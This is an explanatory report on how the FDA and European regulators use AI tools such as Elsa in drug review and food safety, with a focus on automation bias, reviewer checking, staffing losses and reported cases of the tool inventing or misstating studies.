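# AI in drug review and food safety regulation: how agencies use it and the risk of automation bias

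## What agency reviewers do and what automation bias is

Drug and food regulators decide which medicines may be sold and police the safety of food. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does both jobs for most products, while the Department of Agriculture inspects meat and poultry. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines and the European Food Safety Authority assesses risks in food, and the European Commission then makes most of the binding decisions. Staff at such agencies have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise applications, search the scientific literature, sort reports of side effects, screen imports and choose which factories to inspect.

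Officials make the decision in all of these uses. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, FDA leaders call their approach "human in the lead", and at a 2026 conference of food and drug lawyers they stressed that AI makes no regulatory decisions today. They would not rule out letting it do so in the future. Such an arrangement, in which a person must check or approve a system's output before it takes effect, is generally called a human in the loop. How much protection this gives depends on whether the person actually checks. Psychologists call the failure to check automation bias and have studied it since the 1990s, at first mainly among pilots.

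### A new drug application, from filing to signature

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States files a New Drug Application (NDA), or a Biologics License Application for products such as vaccines and antibodies. According to FDA's *Step 4*, an outline of drug review written for patients, the NDA must include reports on all studies, from animal work to the large Phase 3 trials, with their data and analyses. The company also includes its proposed labelling, safety updates, information on patents and the drug's potential for abuse, and any results from studies abroad. The file is usually many thousands of pages long.

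FDA then has 60 days to decide whether to accept the application for review, and can refuse it if it is incomplete. If FDA accepts it, a team of specialists divides up the file. The medical officer reviews the clinical studies, and the statistician checks whether the company ran and analysed them as it had planned beforehand. A pharmacologist or toxicologist reads the animal studies, and a clinical pharmacologist examines how the body absorbs and clears the drug. According to FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities*, chemists, biologists and microbiologists look at composition, manufacturing and stability, and a project manager keeps the review on schedule.

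The reviewers' main task is to test the company's conclusion that the drug is safe and works. *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an FDA page archived in 2009, gives examples. A medical reviewer may reanalyse the drug's effect in a group of patients that the company never looked at separately, or disagree with the company about which patients belong in the analysis and rerun it using a different definition. Inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated, manipulated or withheld data, and others inspect the factory. This is active work, because the reviewer has to think of questions that the application does not raise.

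Congress requires a company to show a drug's effectiveness by "substantial evidence", which the statute defines as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts that would allow such experts to fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug will have its claimed effect. FDA historically took this to mean two trials. Congress amended the law in 1997 to let the agency accept one such trial plus confirmatory evidence, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026). In February 2026, two FDA leaders announced in a medical journal that one trial would become the default, a change that BioSpace's *It’s Official* (2026) described as controversial. Both leaders have since left, and the draft guidance that the agency published afterwards does not explicitly endorse that default.

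The FDA's practice had changed well before that argument was made. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined all novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one. This matters for any tool that helps staff read trials, because when an approval rests on a single trial, a reviewer who misreads it has no second trial to expose the mistake.

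Companies pay fees that fund the review, and in return the agency commits itself to deadlines. FDA aims to act on 90% of standard applications for new molecules within 10 months of the 60-day filing date. For priority applications the period is 6 months, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Counting the 60 days, a company can expect an answer about 12 months after submitting a standard application and about 8 months after submitting a priority one. In its performance report for fiscal year 2025, FDA counted 8 of its 10 review goals as met or exceeded so far, with 1,672 submissions still in progress. Under the drug centre's internal procedure, FDA's *NDAs/BLAs/Efficacy Supplements* (2016), the agency delays its action when a shortage of staff or resources prevents a necessary inspection, even if it then misses the goal.

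Under the same procedure, each specialist writes a primary review. The team leader for that discipline either signs it or, if they disagree, writes a second review explaining why. A cross-discipline team leader then writes a review that draws on all the disciplines, and the division director writes another. Depending on the application, either the division director or the director of the office above signs the letter to the company, which approves the drug or lists the deficiencies preventing approval. When the office director signs, they first write down their reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the staff. FDA notes in a separate procedure on settling disagreements that the official who signs is not always the one who decided. The project manager gathers the reviews into an "action package", the record of the decision.

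Four or five people may sign one approval, but only the primary reviewers routinely work through the company's data. Each person above them reads mostly what the person below has written. If a primary reviewer copies a wrong sentence from an AI summary, the team leader reads it as a colleague's finding.

### Food oversight

Most foods need no approval before they go on sale. Manufacturers are legally responsible for making them safe, and the agency looks for unsafe products. Food additives are the main exception. FDA must be reasonably certain that a substance causes no harm before it can be added to food, unless experts generally recognise it as safe for its intended use. For contaminants such as lead or arsenic, agency scientists estimate how much people take in and the dose at which harm begins, and the agency then decides whether to set a limit or act against a product.

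The rest of the work is mostly choosing where to look. Import staff decide whether to release each shipment, ask for documents, take a sample or refuse entry, and far more shipments arrive than they can open. Inspectors visit food plants at intervals based on risk. When people fall ill, health departments compare cases, laboratories match the bacteria, and investigators trace the suspect food back through shops and distributors to a farm or factory.

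A drug reviewer may spend months on one application and leaves a long written record, while an import officer may spend minutes on a shipment and, if it passes, usually never hears of it again. AI tools therefore affect what a specialist reads and how closely in drug review, but in food they can determine whether anyone looks at a shipment at all. In November 2026 FDA said it intends to use AI in its food programme for import screening and risk assessment, detecting signals in illness reports, analysing nutrition labels, and detecting contaminants and allergens. National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026) reports that the agency gave no timetable for full integration and expects the outputs to inform its staff's analysis, not replace it.

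Recent FDA pages use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" because Executive Order 14434 of September 2026 requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with those terms. They cover the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI (FDA, 2026).

### Four kinds of tool

How an official can check a tool depends on the tool's output. Risk scores rank shipments, firms or cases by predicted risk, and officials use them to decide which to examine. In April 2026, FDA started a pilot in which facilities that AI identifies as low risk become candidates for one-day inspections. The criteria reportedly include product type and inspection history, according to Sidley's *FDA’s Elsa at Eleven Months* (2026), and inspectors can extend the visit once on site. A score alone includes no reasons to weigh, so an official has to gather independent evidence to test it. For a low score, that means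 spending time where the tool indicates time is least needed.

Classification tools sort items into categories, such as reports of serious side effects or labels that lack an allergen warning. An official can usually check one result quickly because the item is short. But when there are fifty thousand reports, nobody rereads them all, so staff tend to check the ones the tool flagged and miss errors among the rest.

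Generated summaries and drafts come from large language models (LLMs), AI models that produce text in answer to a request. EMA's *Guiding principles on the use of large language models in regulatory science* (2024) explains that an LLM is first trained on a large amount of text, and the statistical relations between words and pieces of words are stored as numbers called weights. Developers then adjust the weights with labelled examples to suit particular tasks. This training does not guarantee that a fluent sentence is true. A hallucination is plausible output that is false or that its source does not support, such as a reference to a study that does not exist. EMA adds a problem specific to regulators, which is that the training text may not contain the information needed to answer a question about a new active substance.

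Retrieval-augmented generation reduces this risk. The system first fetches passages from chosen documents, such as the application, and the model then answers from those passages, so a reviewer can trace the answer to its source. The search may still miss the passage that matters, and the model may misstate a passage it did fetch. EMA advises staff to ask for exact quotations so that they can compare them with the documents. This works well against invented or distorted sentences, but it doesn't help when the search misses relevant material, such as a table on page 4,000 of an application.

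FDA defines agentic AI as systems that pursue specific goals by planning, reasoning and executing multi-step actions, with built-in guidelines that include human oversight. Employees choose whether to use it. An agent might find the relevant study reports, extract the figures, run a calculation and draft a paragraph. If it picks the wrong table at the start, the paragraph can be wrong even when every later step is correct, and an official who reads only the paragraph will see no sign of the error. Since May 2026, FDA staff have been able to build their own agents in Elsa, the agency's internal AI assistant. FDA says that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation", but its announcement does not explain how they do so (FDA, 2026).

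### Automation bias and related errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. EMA uses the term more loosely in its principles, to mean overreliance on a language model's output, and tells staff to keep "a healthy scepticism". The narrower definition has the advantage of describing how a person reached a decision. Someone who accepts a correct recommendation without reading it has still shown the bias, even though no harm results. Agreeing with a wrong recommendation after examining the evidence carefully is an ordinary mistake.

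Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated recommendation, and an omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. For example, a medical officer might ask an LLM to summarise why patients left a trial. If the summary says that three patients in the high-dose group left for personal reasons, but their case records describe severe vomiting, an officer who puts that statement into the review makes a commission error. If a summary of liver problems leaves out two patients whose results are in an appendix under an unusual term, an officer who does not look further makes an omission error. This error is harder to prevent because the summary contains no false statement for the officer to notice.

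In food regulation, suppose an exporter changes its name after a shipment of frozen shrimp fails a salmonella test. The scoring system treats it as a new firm and gives its next shipment a low risk score. An import officer who relies on the score and releases the shrimp, even though the paperwork shows the exporter's old address, makes an omission error. If a typing mistake gives a sound shipment a high score and the officer refuses it without reading the laboratory certificate, the officer makes a commission error and the importer bears the loss.

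Officials may also show selective adherence, which means following automated advice mainly when it agrees with what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, describe it as a danger for public agencies separate from automation bias. For example, an import officer who distrusts exporters from one country might accept every high risk score for their goods and second-guess every low one. The officer's frequent overrides would look like independent judgment, while the scores the officer accepted would make a prejudice seem official.

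Algorithm aversion, the opposite of deference, means rejecting automated advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in their 2015 paper *Algorithm Aversion*, about people who lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err. A reviewer who once caught Elsa inventing a reference and has ignored the tool ever since may be prudent or averse. To tell which, one would have to know how often the reviewer errs without it.

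### Why people stop checking

The standard account of what causes automation bias is *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010). They reviewed research on operators who monitor a machine too little and on people who rely too heavily on a decision aid. They argued that the two problems overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. From the experiments then available, they concluded that both experts and novices are susceptible.

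Part of the explanation is that people tend to choose the option that takes the least thinking, and accepting a ready-made recommendation takes little. Agencies also buy these tools to save effort. Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026) relates that FDA officials told the conference staff used to spend about half their time gathering the information they needed for a review. A reviewer who traces every sentence of a summary back to the application loses much of the time the tool saved.

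Later theorists have treated this as a calculation more than a weakness. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the cost of engaging with a task against what they gain by it. In a simple version, a person checks when

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *L* is the loss to that person if an error gets through, and *c* is the cost of checking. Say that a check takes 20 minutes and that an error, if it comes to light, means 10 hours of rework. With a tool that errs in 5% of cases the expected loss is 30 minutes and the check pays. At 2% it is 12 minutes and the check does not. (These figures are invented.) The trouble for a regulator is that *L* here is the official's loss. The patient's or the consumer's may be vastly greater, and it does not enter into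 the official's sum unless the agency finds a way to put it there.

Trust changes the official's impression of *p*. Parasuraman and Manzey describe how people credit automated aids with superior analytical ability, and how good results then reinforce that trust. The operator checks less, nothing bad happens, and the operator learns that checking less is safe. A visible failure interrupts this cycle. Pilots often learn quickly that an instrument was wrong, but a drug reviewer may wait years for a missed side effect to appear in patients, and an import officer may never learn that a released shipment made people ill in five different states. Regulators thus have plenty of experience that builds their trust but see few of the failures that would correct it.

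Attention matters most when people have other work. An official who has a deadline on one file and a tool that seems to be handling another will work on the first, which is sensible up to a point. Parasuraman and Manzey also describe a subtler failure, in which people look at contradicting information without taking it in. A reviewer who expects the original table to match the summary may open the table and see a match even when the two differ. Logs of who opened which document are therefore weak evidence of checking.

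Sharing responsibility can also make people less careful. People often work less hard in groups than alone, and they may come to treat a decision aid as another member of the group. This could happen in drug review, where several people already sign off in turn. The reviewer may rely on the tool, the team leader on the reviewer, and the tool's designers on both. But the same procedure puts names on reviews and requires people to record their disagreements, which should counter this effect. Theory alone cannot establish which effect is stronger in an agency that uses AI.

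An older objection to the whole idea comes from Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that one cannot accuse an operator of monitoring too little without first working out how much monitoring would be right. A rational official would check a very reliable tool only now and then and would sometimes miss an error, so a missed error proves nothing by itself. This is a good objection, and it means an agency cannot tell from a count of unchecked outputs whether it has a problem.

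### A worked example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, two tools each produce 1,000 outputs, such as summaries of safety reports, and errors count equally whether a tool or a reviewer makes them. The older tool gets 5% wrong, and reviewers, who know its faults, catch 80% of the errors. The newer one gets only 2% wrong, but reviewers have come to trust it and catch 30%. Reviewers working unaided on the same 1,000 items would make 30 errors.

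| Arrangement | Errors by the tool | Errors caught | Errors that get through | Share of outputs overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older tool, wary reviewers | 50 | 40 | 10 | 4.0% |
| Newer tool, trusting reviewers | 20 | 6 | 14 | 0.6% |
| No tool | – | – | 30 | – |

The new tool makes 30 fewer errors than its predecessor, but reviewers catch 34 fewer, so four more errors reach the final decision. To do as well as before, reviewers would have to catch half of the new tool's errors. An agency that tested only the software would see the error rate fall from 5% to 2% and miss the increase in errors reaching the final decision.

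Both arrangements still produce fewer errors than reviewers working alone. With the newer tool, this would be true even if nobody checked its output, since it makes 20 errors and the reviewers alone make 30. With the older tool, it is true as long as reviewers catch more than 40% of the tool's errors. Whether a tool helps therefore depends on how total errors with it compare with total errors without it. Evidence that reviewers defer to a tool does not by itself show that the public would be safer if they stopped using it.

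The sum leaves out several things, some of which could reverse the result. It counts all errors equally, but fourteen misspelt drug names matter far less than one missed pattern of liver failure, which can kill people. Ten reviewers working alone also tend to make different mistakes, some of which a colleague will notice, whereas a single tool used across the agency may make the same mistake in every file. And reviewers sometimes "correct" outputs that were right, which telling them to be more suspicious can make more common. If they wrongly changed just 1% of the correct outputs, each arrangement would gain about ten errors, bringing the totals to roughly 20 and 24.

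The last column of the table shows the override rate, which is the share of automated recommendations that officials change or reject. Agencies can collect this figure more easily than any other, but they can learn almost nothing from it alone. A rate of 0.6% fits the trusting reviewers in the example, who miss 14 errors, but it would equally fit reviewers who caught every error from a tool that made only six. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to independently establish the right answer for a sample of outputs.

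The number of errors reviewers make without a tool may also change over time. Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after relying on a tool for it. If reviewers who made 30 errors before the tool arrived would make 45 without it after several years of use, the tool would appear more valuable each year, partly because it had made them worse at working unaided. An agency can detect this only by having staff work without the tool from time to time and scoring the results.

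## How the FDA uses AI in drug review

Most of what the public knows about AI in the FDA's drug review comes from the agency's announcements. These are good evidence of what the FDA has launched and what its leaders intend, but they provide little information about what reviewers do with a summary after reading it. A federal inventory of AI uses adds a count of projects and their stage of development, but the count doesn't reflect how often staff use each tool or how much they rely on it. Staff accounts are the most direct evidence of how reviewers use AI, but they come from a few mostly anonymous people who chose to talk to reporters, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

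### The 2025 pilot and the six-minute claim

On 8 May 2025, FDA announced that it had completed a pilot of generative AI with its scientific reviewers. Commissioner Marty Makary said the pilot's success had blown him away. *5 Open Questions About FDA's AI-Assisted Review Plans* (Dwyer, Shapiro and Cato, 2025) reports that he told every FDA centre to begin deployment immediately and to aim for full integration by the end of June. The agency's drug centre had already formed an internal AI council in August 2024. RAPS noted that FDA did not disclose which products or tasks the pilot involved. According to Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool*, some employees told the health news site STAT that the agency had so far tried the tool only for summarising texts.

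The best-known claim about the tool's speed came with its launch on 2 June, when Makary said in a video that a scientific reviewer had told him work that used to take two to three days now took six minutes (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*). Compared with two eight-hour days, that would be 160 times faster. In the quoted remark, Makary does not name the reviewer or the task, or say whether the six minutes include checking the result.

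The real saving depends heavily on the checking. Let *H* be the time a task takes without the tool, *g* the time the tool needs, *v* the time the reviewer spends checking, *q* the share of drafts that fail the check, and *r* the time it takes to redo one. The average saving is then

*H* − (*g* + *v* + *q* × *r*).

Suppose an AI tool takes six minutes to do a 16-hour task, a proper check takes four hours, and one draft in five fails so badly that the reviewer has to start again. (The figures for checking and failure are invented.) A reviewer who checks every draft saves 8.7 hours on average, more than half the original time. One who skips the check saves 15.9 hours. Either reviewer could truthfully report that the tool did the work in six minutes.

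Makary and Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, later made a more careful version of the claim in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They wrote that FDA reviewers say the tool lets them complete "certain scientific review tasks" in minutes instead of days. As evidence that scientists find it helpful, they cited staff accounts and internal figures showing thousands of daily users. This is reasonable evidence that people like the tool, but heavy use doesn't show how carefully, if at all, they check its output.

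### Elsa's first months and the invented studies

The tool FDA launched that day was Elsa, short for Efficient Language System for Analysis. The first version used Anthropic's language model Claude, and its knowledge ended in April 2024. Two senior officials told Al-Faruque that when they asked it who led the agency, it named Robert Califf, the previous commissioner. Anyone at FDA would spot that mistake, but a reviewer who asked about the known risks of a class of drugs would be much less likely to notice if the answer left out a warning from 2025.

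A reviewer who spoke to Al-Faruque had a better experience. The reviewer uploaded test reports, asked Elsa questions about them and compared them with international technical standards, then checked the answers and found only two minor mistakes. FDA asks all users to check Elsa's answers through an on-screen notice that Elsa can make mistakes and that human experts must make all decisions.

The agency also claimed in June 2025 that Elsa cannot hallucinate when staff use it on document libraries, according to Al-Faruque, in *FDA: If used for document libraries, Elsa cannot hallucinate*. This claim is too strong, because a language model can misstate a document it has been given. The reviewer's two mistakes arose in roughly this kind of use, although the reviewer attributed them to Elsa's outdated knowledge.

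More serious accounts followed on 23 July 2025, in a CNN report by Sarah Owermohle (cited in Pharmaceutical Executive, 2025). CNN spoke with six current and former employees. According to Gizmodo, three had found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, and three said it made up studies or misrepresented real ones, though the two groups may overlap. One employee told CNN, "Anything that you don’t have time to double-check is unreliable." Elsa also could not open many of the documents reviewers need to judge whether a product is safe and effective, according to a shorter version of CNN's story carried by NBC Palm Springs (2025). Margaret Manto and Taylor Giorno of the news site NOTUS reported similar problems, including broken links and citations to nonexistent studies. According to EHN's summary of their article, both critics and supporters of Elsa still saw long-term potential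 in it.

The FDA's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged the problem and said that Elsa was no different from many other large language models, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*. Makary replied that staff did not have to use AI at all. That is a fair answer to an employee who dislikes the tool but a weaker one for the agency, because a team leader who never opens Elsa may still sign a text that a colleague wrote with it.

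These reports are better evidence about the software than about automation bias. A reviewer who tells a journalist about an invented study has already caught the error, so the reports don't show how many errors reviewers missed. Invented references are also among the easiest errors to find, since a search for the title is usually enough, while someone has to read a real study to discover that Elsa has misrepresented it. The employees Al-Faruque interviewed asked for anonymity because they feared professional reprisal, and the same fear may also keep employees quiet at work about mistakes they find.

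### From uploaded files to the agency's own data

The FDA added agentic tools in December 2025 for work that included premarket reviews, inspections and administrative tasks. According to Hogan Lovells, the agency claimed that more than 70% of its staff had used Elsa by then. That figure includes anyone who tried the tool once. Adoption was higher in the centres that regulate devices and biologics than in the drug centre.

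On 6 May 2026, the FDA launched Elsa 4.0 together with HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data), a platform that joins more than 40 application and submission systems from all its centres (FDA, 2026). Elsa can now draft documents, analyse numerical data, draw charts, search a store of web material and turn scanned pages into searchable text. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that the FDA had also replaced Claude with Google's Gemini. The complaints of 2025 therefore concern a different company's model as well as an older version of Elsa. Gemini may make fewer such errors or different ones, but those complaints are not enough to tell which.

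The biggest change for reviewers is that they will no longer have to choose every document Elsa uses. In earlier versions, staff had to upload files in each chat. FDA is now connecting Elsa to HALO so that they can query the agency's data directly. Walsh said that now "Elsa sits on top of our data." This work had only begun in May, and Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* noted some remaining uncertainty about the rollout.

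Uploading files is tedious, but it requires the reviewer to decide which ones matter. A medical officer who uploads the final study report and the latest safety update knows which documents Elsa's answer is based on. When Elsa searches HALO, the software selects the documents. Searching HALO could well reduce omission errors, because it covers old scanned files that a reviewer would never have thought to upload. It should also fix much of the problem employees described to CNN, which was that Elsa could not open the documents they needed.

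With the new arrangement, one bad search can also mislead several people. Athni, a correspondent for a medical journal, warned that errors in retrieval or synthesis are no longer confined to a single query and can spread through a review. Suppose a company submits a table showing four cases of serious liver injury, then replaces it three months later with a corrected table showing nine. Elsa retrieves the old one. The medical officer writes that liver injury was rare, the statistician compares four cases with the number in the placebo group, and whoever checks the proposed label finds that it matches the data. The cross-discipline team leader then sees that the three specialists agree and takes this as confirmation.

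Suppose three specialists each choose their own files, and each has a 2% chance of picking an outdated table. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will be wrong in 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, of applications. All three will be wrong in only 0.0008%, so in almost every bad case the reviews will contain conflicting figures that a team leader can notice. If all three instead rely on the same search, and it returns the outdated table 2% of the time, errors will affect about a third as many applications, but the reviews will always agree and the team leader will see no conflict. In practice, the specialists would phrase their questions differently and might get different tables, so the team leader could still catch some of the errors.

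The FDA has a partial safeguard against this. At the 2026 conference on food and drug law, officials said the agency connects its models to data through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way for a language model to request information from other software. According to Skadden, MCP keeps an audit trail, so staff can trace an output to its source. The trail helps less in the liver example, because it would lead the reviewer to a real table, and the reviewer would still have to know that a newer one exists.

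Walsh also expects Elsa to become the main way staff access FDA's systems and data. If it does, Makary's assurance that staff need not use AI will mean less than it did in 2025, because a reviewer who distrusts Elsa would need another way to open the files.

### Tasks in use and tasks announced

FDA has announced more uses for AI than its staff have described in public. The table sets out the main ones.

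| Task | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Reviewing clinical protocols (the plans for trials) | FDA described this as a current use in June 2025 |
| Summarising adverse events, comparing labels, writing database code | FDA listed these among Elsa's abilities at launch |
| Answering questions about uploaded test reports | One reviewer described doing this to Al-Faruque |
| Writing meeting notes and summaries | Employees told CNN they did this, according to Gizmodo |
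| Sorting public comments on guidance | Officials said in 2026 that staff do this, according to Skadden |
| Reviewing documents for litigation | Officials said FDA had piloted this, according to Skadden |
| Analysing data, drafting documents, running custom agents | FDA announced these as new features in May 2026 |

An agency's announcement can describe a use of AI that has not yet begun. In its launch notice for Elsa, the FDA said it was already using the tool to pick high-priority inspection targets. Axios reported the same day, based on details the agency had shared before the launch, that it would do so soon.

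It is less certain whether FDA uses AI for literature searches. The employees who received invented references had presumably asked Elsa about published research, so some staff did use it this way in 2025, whether or not FDA intended them to. Briefly's *Drink Whole Milk, Eat Red Meat, and Use ChatGPT* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes FDA, uses AI to redact documents for public-records requests, but that does not establish that FDA's drug reviewers do so.

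Reviewers are also piloting systems that scan thousands of pages of a submission for contradictions or for data that need an expert's attention, according to Hogan Lovells' *How FDA itself is using AI*. The risk of omission errors, in which reviewers miss problems the system didn't flag, depends on whether they still read the rest of the file.

FDA's cancer specialists appear to have gone furthest in testing their tools. According to a meeting summary on Citizen Portal, they have one pilot for a library of prompts (written instructions for a language model) and another for the plans that companies submit for studies in children. Experienced users try the prompts on applications that FDA has already reviewed and compare the results. Staff then use the AI output alongside a traditional review. The summary gives no results from the pilots. Testing prompts on past applications is a sensible way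 to find bad ones before they do harm, but it measures agreement with past reviewers, so any mistake they made counts as the right answer.

The number of AI uses that FDA reported in the federal inventory rose by 148% between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, according to an analysis by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. FDA had the largest increase of the four health agencies covered in Fierce Biotech's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA*. But the think tank cautioned that some of the growth across the Department of Health and Human Services may reflect new reporting requirements rather than new tools. The FDA figure also covers all of the agency's work, including food, devices and office administration.

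Fierce Biotech lists 13% of the FDA's AI uses as pre-deployment, 12% as pilots, 42% as deployed and none as retired. These figures are probably counts mislabelled as percentages, since the FDA's add up to 67 and those for the National Institutes of Health add up to 124. A total of 67 also fits the reported growth, because a rise from 27 to 67 is 148%. If so, the FDA had 42 AI tools in use in 2025, though some may be unrelated to drugs.

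FDA reviewers can also use a chatbot other than Elsa, because HHS gave all its employees access to ChatGPT in September 2025. Elsa's audit trail will not cover questions they type into other programs.

### Staff and leadership

The FDA promises that its experts verify everything Elsa produces, which requires enough experts with enough time. HHS dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began to rehire some of them in May. Others retired early or resigned. The agency said it lost one-fifth of its review staff over the year (Gingery, 2026, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*). If the workload stays the same and nobody replaces those who left, each remaining reviewer has 25% more work. Deadlines for drug applications are fixed, so time spent checking a summary must be taken from another part of the review.

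The FDA has been slow to replace the staff it lost. Hiring at its drug and biologics centres rose in the last three months of 2025, but more people left than joined (Gingery 2026, *US FDA’s Drugs, Biologics Centers See Increased Hiring*). By June 2026, the agency was trying to fill about 2,200 posts and had found 600 people. Michael Davis, then acting head of the drug centre, said that departures there had returned to their historical rate (BioSpace, *FDA hiring 2,200 people to staff up after last year’s DOGE cuts*). In November the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

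To cope, managers have lent staff from one team to another. This gets the work done, but a reviewer on loan may know the drugs less well and be less likely to notice errors about them. Athni also warns that reviewers who repeatedly leave synthesis and analysis to AI could lose those skills. A reviewer who joined in 2026 may have learned the job with Elsa from the first week, and so lack the years of unaided work that experienced reviewers can draw on.

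FDA's leadership has changed even faster than its workforce. Troy Tazbaz, who played a key role in the agency's AI policy, stepped down as head of its digital health centre early in the Trump administration, according to Citeline's *Digital Health Head, AI Leader Tazbaz Leaves US FDA*. Makary, Elsa's chief promoter, resigned in May 2026, the month its version 4.0 came out. After his departure, BioPharma Dive predicted that AI would stay at FDA but its progress might be uneven. Between the start of 2025 and Makary's exit, at least ten people had led the drug and biologics centres, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*.

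In September 2026, HHS named Jared Seehafer as FDA's first Deputy Commissioner for Technology and Artificial Intelligence, giving one senior official responsibility for the agency's AI strategy. Seehafer had joined FDA as an adviser in August 2025, after co-founding and running a company that sells quality-management software (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*). FDA has also set up two councils to oversee and support its use of AI. However, Seehafer's superiors keep changing. Kyle Diamantas ran FDA on an interim basis after Makary left. In November, the White House withdrew its nominee for the permanent post, Heidi Overton, and on 30 November HHS announced that Sara Brenner would replace Diamantas as acting commissioner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

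This turnover makes checking harder because the leaders who ran the pilot and made the promises about Elsa are no longer there to account for them. A programme to measure reviewers' errors with and without AI would take a year or more and might produce unwelcome results, so an acting commissioner has little reason to start one. The cuts also made it harder for outsiders to ask questions. The FDA lost its entire communications team in early 2025, and BioSpace's reporters found that the department rarely answered questions sent through the online form they then had to use.

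### The case for AI-assisted review

Supporters of using AI in drug review argue that delay harms patients. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified and their families can sue, but people who die while FDA spends an extra month reviewing a good drug usually never learn that a treatment was close. If a hypothetical new drug would prevent 1,200 deaths a year, each month of delay would mean 100 more deaths, though most new drugs save far fewer people. Supporters conclude that the slow, careful review critics want to protect also does serious harm, and that a tool that shortens it without lowering its quality is worth having even if it sometimes errs.

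They also argue that much of a reviewer's day needs no scientific judgement. In Athni's example, a reviewer assessing a new surgical implant may need earlier FDA submissions, clearances for related devices, the main clinical trial and reports of problems after sale. These records are in separate systems, but HALO lets the reviewer query them together. Drug reviewers face similar searches. Reviewers can use the time saved to reanalyse the trial or test the company's explanations, which is the work that most protects patients.

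The staff shortage strengthens this argument. A team that has lost a fifth of its members may not have a reviewer with time to read every page, though critics tend to compare Elsa with such a reviewer. Without a summary to check quickly, the team may only skim a 500-page report. FDA's deputy chief of staff had this sort of problem in mind when describing AI as a possible "icebreaker to plow through the gridlock", according to Hogan Lovells.

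Makary and O'Neill also favored moving quickly because they believed the previous administration had published long frameworks and achieved little. Their own approach was to pilot a tool, deploy it and improve it. Elsa did improve between 2025 and 2026, at least in what it can do, and FDA would have learned less about its faults if only a handful of people had used it. USC Schaeffer Center (2025) also saw potential for AI to transform FDA's operations, and recommended that the agency extend advanced tools beyond product reviews, building on its experience with inspections and food imports.

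However, faster reading brings a drug to patients sooner only if reading is what holds up the decision. FDA also has to inspect factories and trial sites and wait for companies to answer its questions. If reviewers finish early but an inspection does not take place until month nine, patients get the drug no sooner. Mistakes can also cause delay, as when a reviewer relies on a wrong summary and asks the company for a study it has already done. A harmful drug can quickly cancel any gains. In the invented example, one bad approval that kills 600 people before FDA withdraws the drug would cancel the benefit of approving six good drugs a month sooner.

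Supporters could answer most of this with data on review times and errors, with and without the tool. The figures FDA's leaders have quoted mainly concern how many people use Elsa. Counts of the agency's decisions are a poor substitute for data on the tool's effects. BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026) reports that FDA issued 79 decisions in the first half of 2026, compared with 85 in the same period of 2025, while approvals of novel products rose from 19 to 26. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that the 2026 figures largely reflect the previous year's turmoil. He added that the 2025 figures may have been unusually high because staff hurried to finish work during layoffs and early retirements.

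Such counts are also too early to reflect the newest tools. Reviewers working on early 2026 decisions had access to the first versions of Elsa for much of the process, but to Elsa 4.0 for less than eight weeks. A standard application submitted the day Elsa 4.0 launched would not reach its target date until about May 2027.

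## How other medicines regulators use AI in their own work

European regulators have built up a collection of mostly narrow AI tools, developed in several countries and partly shared. They could not have introduced a single assistant the way FDA introduced Elsa. EMA runs the procedures for medicines that companies want to sell across the European Union, but national agencies supply most of the assessors (the European word for reviewers), so EMA cannot order all of them to start using one program by a set date.

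EMA has published lists of AI tools and the result of one accuracy test, while FDA's leaders have mainly quoted usage figures. But the European documents, like FDA's announcements, are much better evidence of which tools exist than of how carefully anyone checks them.

### Scientific Explorer

Scientific Explorer, launched in March 2024, is a search engine that assessors can use to find scientific advice EMA has already given. Before a large trial, a company can ask EMA whether its plan would produce the evidence EMA needs, and EMA replies in a scientific advice letter. An assessor advising on a trial without a placebo group in a rare muscle disease, for example, can search for what EMA told earlier companies in the same position.

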